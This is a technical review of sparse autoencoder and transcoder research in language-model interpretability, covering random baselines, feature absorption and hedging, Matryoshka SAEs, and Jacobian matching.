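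No architecture recovered the features fully here either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the F1 score to measure how well each latent's activity matched that of its closest feature. A score of 1 means the latent had no false alarms and no misses. Matryoshka SAEs did best, at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained more information about the features than the SAEs extracted.

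Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to best fit the part of the input not yet reconstructed, gave the best reconstructions, but their latents matched the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. The SAEs were using the overlaps to improve reconstruction, much as in the calculation with 20 steps above.

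Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on this benchmark, with their own training settings. TopK again had the best recovery. With an L0 of 20, it explained 90 per cent of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.64. BatchTopK with an L0 of 100 explained 89 per cent, but its average similarity was only 0.49. Random directions would score about 0.13. Among SAEs with the same L0, explained variance and recovery gave nearly the same ranking, so explained variance did provide some information about recovery. But Matryoshka came last here and first in the original study, which suggests that the ranking of architectures depends heavily on how researchers train them and measure recovery.

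Both artificial datasets assume that every feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts in real networks may not be single directions, and that nobody knows how many features or how much overlap would be realistic.

### Random parts in an SAE for a real model

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose learning was restricted. One version, the frozen decoder, keeps its random starting directions and trains only the encoder, so a good score would not require learned directions. Another, the frozen encoder, keeps its random encoder weights and learns only the thresholds and the decoder directions. If it scores well, the score does not require learning which inputs should activate which latent.

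In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must stay within about 37 degrees of where it started (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This baseline tests whether SAEs get good scores by making small adjustments to random directions, which is known as lazy training. Korznikov and colleagues suspected this because one of their SAEs explained 80 per cent of the variance after a twentieth of its training, when most of its directions were still close to where they had started. By the end of training it explained 86 per cent.

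Korznikov and colleagues compared the versions on explained variance and three other common measures. Automated interpretability measures whether a short description predicts when a latent is active. They picked 200 latents at random from each SAE and gave the language model GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated each one. The model wrote a description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model received the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the latent, and had to identify which ones did. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

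Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents indicate a known concept, such as a profession or a positive sentiment. For each concept, the procedure finds the latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a linear classifier on the top one or five of these latents and measures its accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Causal editing, which follows a test called RAVEL, measures whether changing some latents alters one fact in the model's output and leaves others alone. For example, the test encodes the word "Paris" with the SAE, then uses a trained mask to select which latents' values to replace with those for "Tokyo". After the edit, the language model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the target fact and for preserving the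 others. An edit that did nothing would preserve the other facts but fail to change the target, so it would score about 0.5.

The table gives average results over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. The last row shows what an SAE would score if it provided no useful information.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
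|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| No information | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match trained SAEs, and that the standard measures therefore cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

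### How close the frozen versions came

The word "match" is too strong for some of these results. In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained SAE with different frozen versions on different measures. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one. No single frozen version performed about as well as the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder scored 0.55 for editing, only slightly better than the score for an edit with no effect.

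Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across three layers in two models. The fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each SAE was run only three times, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions were equal.

Measurement noise hides some of the differences. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Two single evaluations had to differ by about 0.035 to exceed this noise when probing with one latent, but by only 0.012 with five. In the unrounded results, the frozen decoder trailed the fully trained SAE by 0.029 with one latent and by 0.052 with five. The close result with one latent therefore partly reflects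 an imprecise test.

Similar causal editing scores sometimes mean that neither SAE worked. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the frozen versions scored 0.49 to 0.51, all close to the result for an edit with no effect. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder failed to train. It explained none of the variance and scored at chance level on probing, but it still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type.

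These results still support the weaker conclusion that an SAE with random directions can get a probing score researchers might have taken as evidence of learned features. High scores are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, and Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new architecture.

In Chanin's wider audit, most of the standard measures could not reliably distinguish close variants of one architecture, and none separated SAEs as cleanly as reconstruction error did. But the Matching Pursuit SAEs show that a precise measure can still measure the wrong thing.

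### What the frozen versions could still learn

The soft-frozen decoder still lets latents partly align with features. It keeps each latent's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which allows a perpendicular part of length up to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can turn towards a feature until their cosine similarity is about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach the exact direction of a given feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵, but this does not rule out a substantial partial match.

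They also tried tighter limits. With the limit at 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature it started perpendicular to. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing and editing scores therefore depend little on how far the directions can move, although a similarity of 0.31 is still about 15 times what a random direction would typically have.

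In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder's directions are fixed, but the encoder can still learn. Automated interpretability and sparse probing use only the latents' activity, which the encoder controls, so the frozen-encoder baseline is a more demanding test of both. That baseline did much worse in automated interpretability, where only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7.

Even a frozen encoder's input is the activations of a trained language model. Related texts tend to have similar activations, so a random direction with a high threshold may pick out texts on one subject. A description of that latent can then be true, but the structure it describes comes from the language model, not from anything the SAE learned. Sparse probing also benefits from the number of latents because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of the tens of thousands in a dictionary will correlate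 with almost any concept by chance.

They suggest, but do not claim to have confirmed, that a frozen SAE's encoder mainly learns to choose useful combinations from a large stock of random directions. Fully trained SAEs seem to do more than this. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs trained on Pythia-410M with different random seeds eventually became 4.3 to 4.7 times as similar to each other as random dictionaries are. They would not converge like this if they stayed close to their random starting points.

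### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. For each of several Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained SAEs on the trained network, on the network before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. As a control, they used the trained network but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

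In their main interpretability test, called fuzzing, a language model first describes a latent from examples. It then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

For Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was broadly similar for both kinds of network. In the smallest models, the randomised networks had lower interpretability scores than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues could not usefully compare the SAEs' effects on next-token loss, because a random network predicts badly whether or not an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations.

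Even a random network receives language as input. Each token enters with its own fixed vector, which the residual stream carries forward through the layers. All activations at the word "file" therefore have something in common, even deep inside the network. An SAE can devote a latent to this shared part, and a language model can easily describe the latent as "the word 'file'" and predict correctly where it will be active. The control supports this explanation, because when every token got a fresh vector instead of a fixed one, labels for the latents did no better than chance, even in the trained network.

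Random layers can also preserve sparse structure already in their input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z holds their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but z does not, so an SAE can still find a sparse description. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with a nonlinear layer could also make data easier to describe sparsely. They did not determine how much each effect contributes in a full transformer.

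The latents of trained and randomised networks did differ in a way that the interpretability scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if latents there represented more abstract properties, whereas latents in randomised networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

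Researchers replying to the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made the same point about the scores. One noted that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, which would raise the average for random networks. Another quoted Anthropic's 2023 check of a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic found many single-token latents, but the others responded to seemingly arbitrary sets of texts and had no sensible interpretation.

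Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues claim that trained SAEs learn nothing meaningful. Two dictionaries can get the same score and still differ in ways the score does not measure. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest recurrence across seeds as a further check. When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, descriptions of the latents also scored well, but the latents did not recur across seeds. Li's comparison of matched latents from different runs included SAEs with frozen random directions. The test was whether removing each latent in a pair had sufficiently similar effects. Many pairs from two trained SAEs passed, but no pair of a trained latent and its match in a frozen SAE did. This is partly a result of the test's design, because a random direction is rarely close to a trained one.

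*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing interpretability methods in general against random networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Probes, maps of which inputs influenced an output, and circuit-finding methods have also all produced plausible explanations of random networks. But the paper calls passing this test a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well.

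## Feature splitting and absorption: readable labels with hidden exceptions

An SAE can find genuine features and still mislead people about when those features are present. Researchers usually label a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts can't reveal cases where it should have activated and didn't. Training for sparsity produces such gaps when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, but a latent for starting with S may not activate on it if another latent already represents "short".

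### Splitting

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one latent from the smaller SAE. This is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

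The narrower latents can all have accurate labels. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who looks at both latents can see the split, and Chanin and colleagues point out that such a pair may be more useful for some purposes than a single "starts with L" latent.

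Splitting can still remove a general latent that matters. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The language model may use the general property "punctuation mark", but the dictionary no longer has a latent for it. The direction for that property remains only as a shared part of the three narrower directions.

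### The arithmetic of absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but has exceptions. Suppose 5 per cent of all tokens start with S, and the word "short" makes up 1 per cent of all tokens. Let s and w be perpendicular unit vectors representing "starts with S" and "short". Ignoring all other features, the activation is s for most S-words and s + w for "short".

The true dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both latents are active on "short". In the absorbed dictionary, the decoder direction of the "short" latent is s + w, so this latent alone can reconstruct the activation. The encoder of the "starts with S" latent measures the amount of s minus that of w, which gives 1 for other S-words and 0 for "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly.

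| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| Other words starting with S | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| All other tokens | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Average per token | | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The training loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times a sparsity term, where λ is positive. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the loss is 0.06λ for the true dictionary and 0.05λ for the absorbed one. Training therefore favours the absorbed dictionary, although its "starts with S" latent misses a fifth of the S-words.

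Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of s the "short" latent has absorbed. The total strength of the two latents, which an L1 penalty measures, averages

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. In the example this is 0.01 × (2 − δ) + 0.04, which falls steadily from 0.06 to 0.05 as δ rises. Training can thus reach full absorption in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. The formula allows the decoder direction of the "short" latent, w + δs, to be longer than 1. If the SAE fixes every decoder direction at length 1, the absorbing latent needs a strength of √2 and the total is about 0.054, still below 0.06.

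TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still improve their reconstruction score at a given L0. If absorption means that one fewer latent fires on "short", the SAE can use another latent to reconstruct something else in the activation. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on artificial data with 12 features.

Absorption can occur even when the general feature does not always accompany the specific one. In another artificial dataset, the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5 per cent of its appearances. The general latent had a strength of 1.00 when its feature occurred alone, but only 0.67 when both features were present. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

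### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Spelling is a convenient test because anyone can check a word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

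Most letters had one or two latents that clearly corresponded to the probe, but no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, latents tended to be right when active but missed many cases. With a high L0, they missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe for S classified that word correctly and the model could name its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 normally did on S-words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

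To test whether the language model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference far more than removing any other latent. Removing everything in latent 1085 except the S direction had no significant effect. The model therefore got the first letter from a latent whose examples suggest it represents only the word "short".

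### Measuring how common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a general test. For each letter, they first identified the main latents, adding another only if it raised a sparse probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. This threshold keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L, from counting as absorption. They then collected words that the full probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents.

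A word counted as a case of absorption if one latent affected the model's answer far more than any other (by at least 1.0 on the scale of score differences) and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.025). The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider SAEs and those with a lower L0 generally had higher absorption rates, and rates varied widely between letters. Bussmann and colleagues later used a test based on the same method and measured a rate of 0.49 for a Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

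The original test probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words where several latents share the S direction or where the main latent is only weakened. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the activation at the word has little effect.

Absorption matters most when someone relies on a latent as a detector. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour as possible targets for monitoring. A latent labelled "deception" could fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own latent, and researchers would not see this from its strongest examples. To measure such gaps, they need independent labels, like the first letters of words, but they often use SAEs for concepts that nobody has labelled.

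### Hedging: too few latents

Making the SAE smaller reduces absorption but causes a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. When an SAE has too few latents to represent every feature, some features have no latent of their own. If one of these tends to occur with a feature that has a latent, the SAE can reduce its error by mixing some of the first feature into the second feature's latent.

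An example with a single latent shows why. Suppose a general feature occurs alone in 30 per cent of activations and together with a specific feature in another 10 per cent. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, it misses the specific one each time, and the mean squared error is 0.10. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent is tilted about 17 degrees towards the specific feature, so that it matches neither feature. The tilt makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the general feature occurs alone but much better when both occur.

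When two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the negative amount never makes the latent active more often. Nor does it help with the general and specific features, since the general latent is already active whenever the specific feature is present. A stronger penalty can help when two features are positively correlated but each sometimes occurs alone.

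To look for hedging in SAEs on language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones took over, they should lose those parts. As predicted, the old decoder directions shifted more along the new directions than along random ones. The effect was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

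In a separate test, they added just one latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

### Sparse but wrong: too low an L0

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average and random correlations between them. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

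They then compared the SAE with an L0 of 5 to an SAE built by hand from the 50 true directions and held to the same L0. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the hand-built one. With only 5 latents for 11 active features, the hand-built SAE has to leave out more than half of the active features. A mixed latent recovers some of this loss on average by adding a little of the features that usually occur with its main one.

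Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. The true dictionary would have higher error there than an incorrect one at any L0 below the true value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error below this value, so some small change to it always lowers the error. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from the true features.

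Mixing affects attempts to steer a model by strengthening one latent. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects rarely occur together. Strengthening that latent would push the model in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a proxy: the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, which should rise when many latents contain parts of the same features. On the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

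The evidence rules out very low L0 values more convincingly than it identifies a correct one. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity stayed near its minimum over a wide range of L0. The best L0 may also differ between latents. In *A is for Absorption*, which used different SAEs and a different task, first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and latents for rare letters such as z did best at the lowest values.

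### The search for canonical units

If small SAEs suffer from hedging and large ones from absorption, an intermediate size might give the right list of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Many of an SAE's latents change when only the random seed changes, which counts against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity, mainly on SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2.

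"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete using SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into the smaller one. If an inserted latent lowers the reconstruction error, it adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which is now counted twice. The paper calls these reconstruction latents, and they replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

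Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a latent from the larger SAE usually lowered the error when added to the smaller one if its similarity to every latent there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE was incomplete, since its error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

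Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby included units for sport, Ireland, and words starting with R.

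Given only the descriptions of the units in a latent's breakdown, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The units also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. This suggests that many latents in large SAEs are combinations of simpler ones. For example, an SAE with separate latents for three colours and three shapes needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while an SAE with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one.

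However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the rest could be specific to Einstein. Absorption would also make the Einstein latent decomposable even if the language model had an Einstein feature, because the latent's direction would absorb general properties such as "starts with E". And the meta-SAE is an SAE too, so its units are no more certain to be the ones the model uses than the original latents are. The results show that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic, but they don't identify the units the model uses.

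Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### How serious the problem is

That advice fits a more favourable view of splitting. Language has real hierarchies, so "punctuation mark" and "comma" can both be correct descriptions of the same token. A small SAE and a large one may be like maps at different scales, each useful for some purposes. Even absorption loses no information in the example of "short", since another latent's decoder contains the missing S direction and the activation is rebuilt exactly.

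Chanin and colleagues suggest using this fact to discover hierarchies. Under absorption, the general latent's encoder subtracts the specific feature but its decoder does not, and the specific latent's decoder contains the general feature but its encoder does not. Other causes could also make a latent's encoder and decoder differ, so a mismatch would suggest a hierarchy without proving one.

This defence applies to the dictionary as a whole, but people usually interpret latents one at a time. Someone tracing how the model names the first letter of "short" would have to know that latent 1085 carries that information. Many other words may have similar latents, and a description of the computation would need to include them all.

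### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, in which each of several nested groups of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five groups, the smallest containing the first 2,048 latents and the largest all 65,536. The training loss sums the five reconstruction errors.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest group has to reconstruct that activation without the S direction, and its error rises. The "short" latent can't compensate because it is not part of that reconstruction. Training therefore favors keeping general latents active.

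The table compares Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka SAE explained two percentage points less variance than the BatchTopK SAE, so a choice based on explained variance alone would have favoured BatchTopK. It also took about 50 per cent longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the language model, the two SAEs gave comparable next-token loss at larger values of L0.

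Automated interpretability also gave the two designs similar scores, despite the tenfold difference in absorption. A random sample of texts on which a latent doesn't activate will contain few of its exceptions, so a label such as "starts with S" can correctly predict the latent's behavior on almost every sampled text.

Bussmann and colleagues also showed the difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names also activated on both.

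Other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than it first appeared. They did far better than the alternatives on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, two tests of how cleanly an SAE isolates a concept. Chanin later found that scores on both tests could fall as an SAE's training continued, and recommended against using either. But that audit did not cover the absorption test, and Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on artificial data.

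### What the remedies leave unsolved

The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are themselves small SAEs, which are prone to hedging, so *Feature Hedging* describes the design as trading absorption for hedging. *HiPACE* (2026) encounters the same problem in its mathematical analysis of an innermost group with only one latent. The average activation contains the specific features as well as the general one, so the analysis needs an extra assumption to make that latent point along the general feature alone.

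Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner groups' errors adjustable weights in the loss. On artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group produced nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, making each group's weight about three-quarters of the next larger group's improved sparse probing and reduced splitting compared with both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs, while absorption remained low. But different features can need different weights, so one setting cannot always remove both hedging and absorption.

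*C²R* (2026) tries to reduce absorption with less damage to reconstruction by adding a constraint to BatchTopK training that encourages consistency across samples. It reports the lowest absorption and splitting among methods with high reconstruction fidelity, a group that excludes Matryoshka SAEs.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Earlier methods looked for pairs in which the specific latent is active only when the general one is. Absorption makes that test fail because it turns off the general latent when the specific one is active. Cao and colleagues add a condition on how the two latents reconstruct activations, and report much better recovery of hierarchical pairs with competitive results on several standard benchmarks.

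Absorption occurs with visual data as well as language. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared current methods on visual data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* The latents generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but both complete and partial absorption made those hierarchies worse.

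## Transcoders that match a model's outputs by a different computation

A transcoder can produce a layer's correct output by steps that the layer doesn't take. This can mislead people about how the network computes, just as absorption can mislead them about what the network represents.

### From states to computations

In the weather example, temperature and pressure describe a day correctly, and so do the two mixtures of them. We have less freedom in how we describe a computation. One program can sort a list by swapping neighbouring items until the list is in order, and another by splitting the list, sorting the halves and merging them. Both return the same list, but a description of how the first program works would be wrong for the second.

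In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on preliminary results, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underestimated this difference when they adopted transcoders in 2024. A transcoder that uses a different mechanism from the layer it imitates may match the layer's outputs on the training data but differ on unfamiliar inputs.

A transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the model's, because each transcoder replaces one layer and researchers compare its output with the network's real values after a single nonlinear step. Olah points out that a sorting program forced to match another program's memory after every step would probably have to be the same program.

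Imitating a computation can even help to find the right features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared a transcoder with an SAE on a network with known features. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, versus 0.465 for the SAE's decoder directions. According to the paper, the transcoder did better because it has to reproduce the layer's behaviour across its inputs, which rules out some convenient but wrong directions. Still, its directions were only roughly right, even though its normalised error was nearly zero (0.01).

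### A latent that memorises one input

Olah's example uses a function simple enough to check by hand, the absolute value. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so two ReLU neurons per entry compute the function exactly:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

The inputs were vectors whose entries were each either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs and their absolute values learned almost exactly the two-neuron solution, with one latent for each entry's positive values and one for its negative values.

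Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over, in about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra latent, which added

p × ReLU(w(p·x) − b)

to the output, where w and b are learned numbers and p·x is the sum of the first three entries of x. With w = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the latent has a strength of 3 − 2 = 1 on p and outputs p, which is the correct answer. It stays silent unless the first three entries add up to more than 2, which seldom happens by chance. The ordinary latents for those three entries also shifted, so that they no longer activated on p.

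The absolute value function doesn't treat p differently from any other input. Only the transcoder memorised p, but someone reading it would conclude that the original had too.

A transcoder learns a memorising latent only if the training data repeats an input and training rewards sparsity. Memorising the repeated input p reduces the number of active latents on it from three to one. If p makes up 5 per cent of the data, this saves 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 active latents per input on average. Olah varied how often the input was repeated and how strongly training rewarded sparsity, and found that the product of the two determined whether memorising latents formed.

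Language models memorise some of their training text, and a faithful transcoder should have latents for it. But text that appeared many times in a language model's training data is probably also common in the transcoder's, so a latent for a familiar passage doesn't by itself show whether the language model or the transcoder memorised it.

### Jacobian matching

The difference appears when p changes slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the first three outputs should change from (1, 1, 1) to (1.1, 1, 1). The memorising latent instead has a strength of 3.1 − 2 = 1.1 and contributes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), as if each output depended on all three inputs.

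The Jacobian of a layer is the table of all these sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For the first three entries near p, the two Jacobians are

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁, original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂, original | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃, original | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y₁, y₂ and y₃, memorising latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Other values of w don't help, because all nine of the latent's entries equal w.

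Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians, a method called Jacobian matching. Computing a full Jacobian for every input would be very expensive. Instead, one can draw a random direction v and compare how the two systems respond to a small step along it:

‖J_original v − J_transcoder v‖².

Averaged over many random directions, this is proportional to the full squared difference.

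One reason to expect Jacobians to carry information about mechanisms is that they reflect the weights in use on a given input. In a ReLU layer, each active neuron contributes its output weights multiplied by its input weights, and the Jacobian is the sum of these contributions. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change the Jacobian, since neither affects what the layer does.

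In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent. The latents for the first three entries stayed slightly tilted.

Olah cautions that a transcoder could satisfy the Jacobian penalty by manipulating its slopes. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to a sparsity penalty based on activation strength, but it can change the Jacobian a great deal. Olah used a sparsity penalty closer to a plain count of active latents, which makes this strategy less effective.

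The other problem is superposition. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian will contain one strong component for the active feature and perhaps nine weak ones from the other features. A transcoder that copied all ten components would reproduce this interference along with the mechanism, so a perfect match is not the goal. Nobody knows how close a match to expect from a faithful transcoder.

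This makes the measurements on real models hard to judge. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP layer it imitates, in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity was about 0.3, and nearly all of it came from latents whose encoder and decoder directions closely matched those of a single neuron. Keeping only these latents still gave 0.3, while removing them left only about 0.05.

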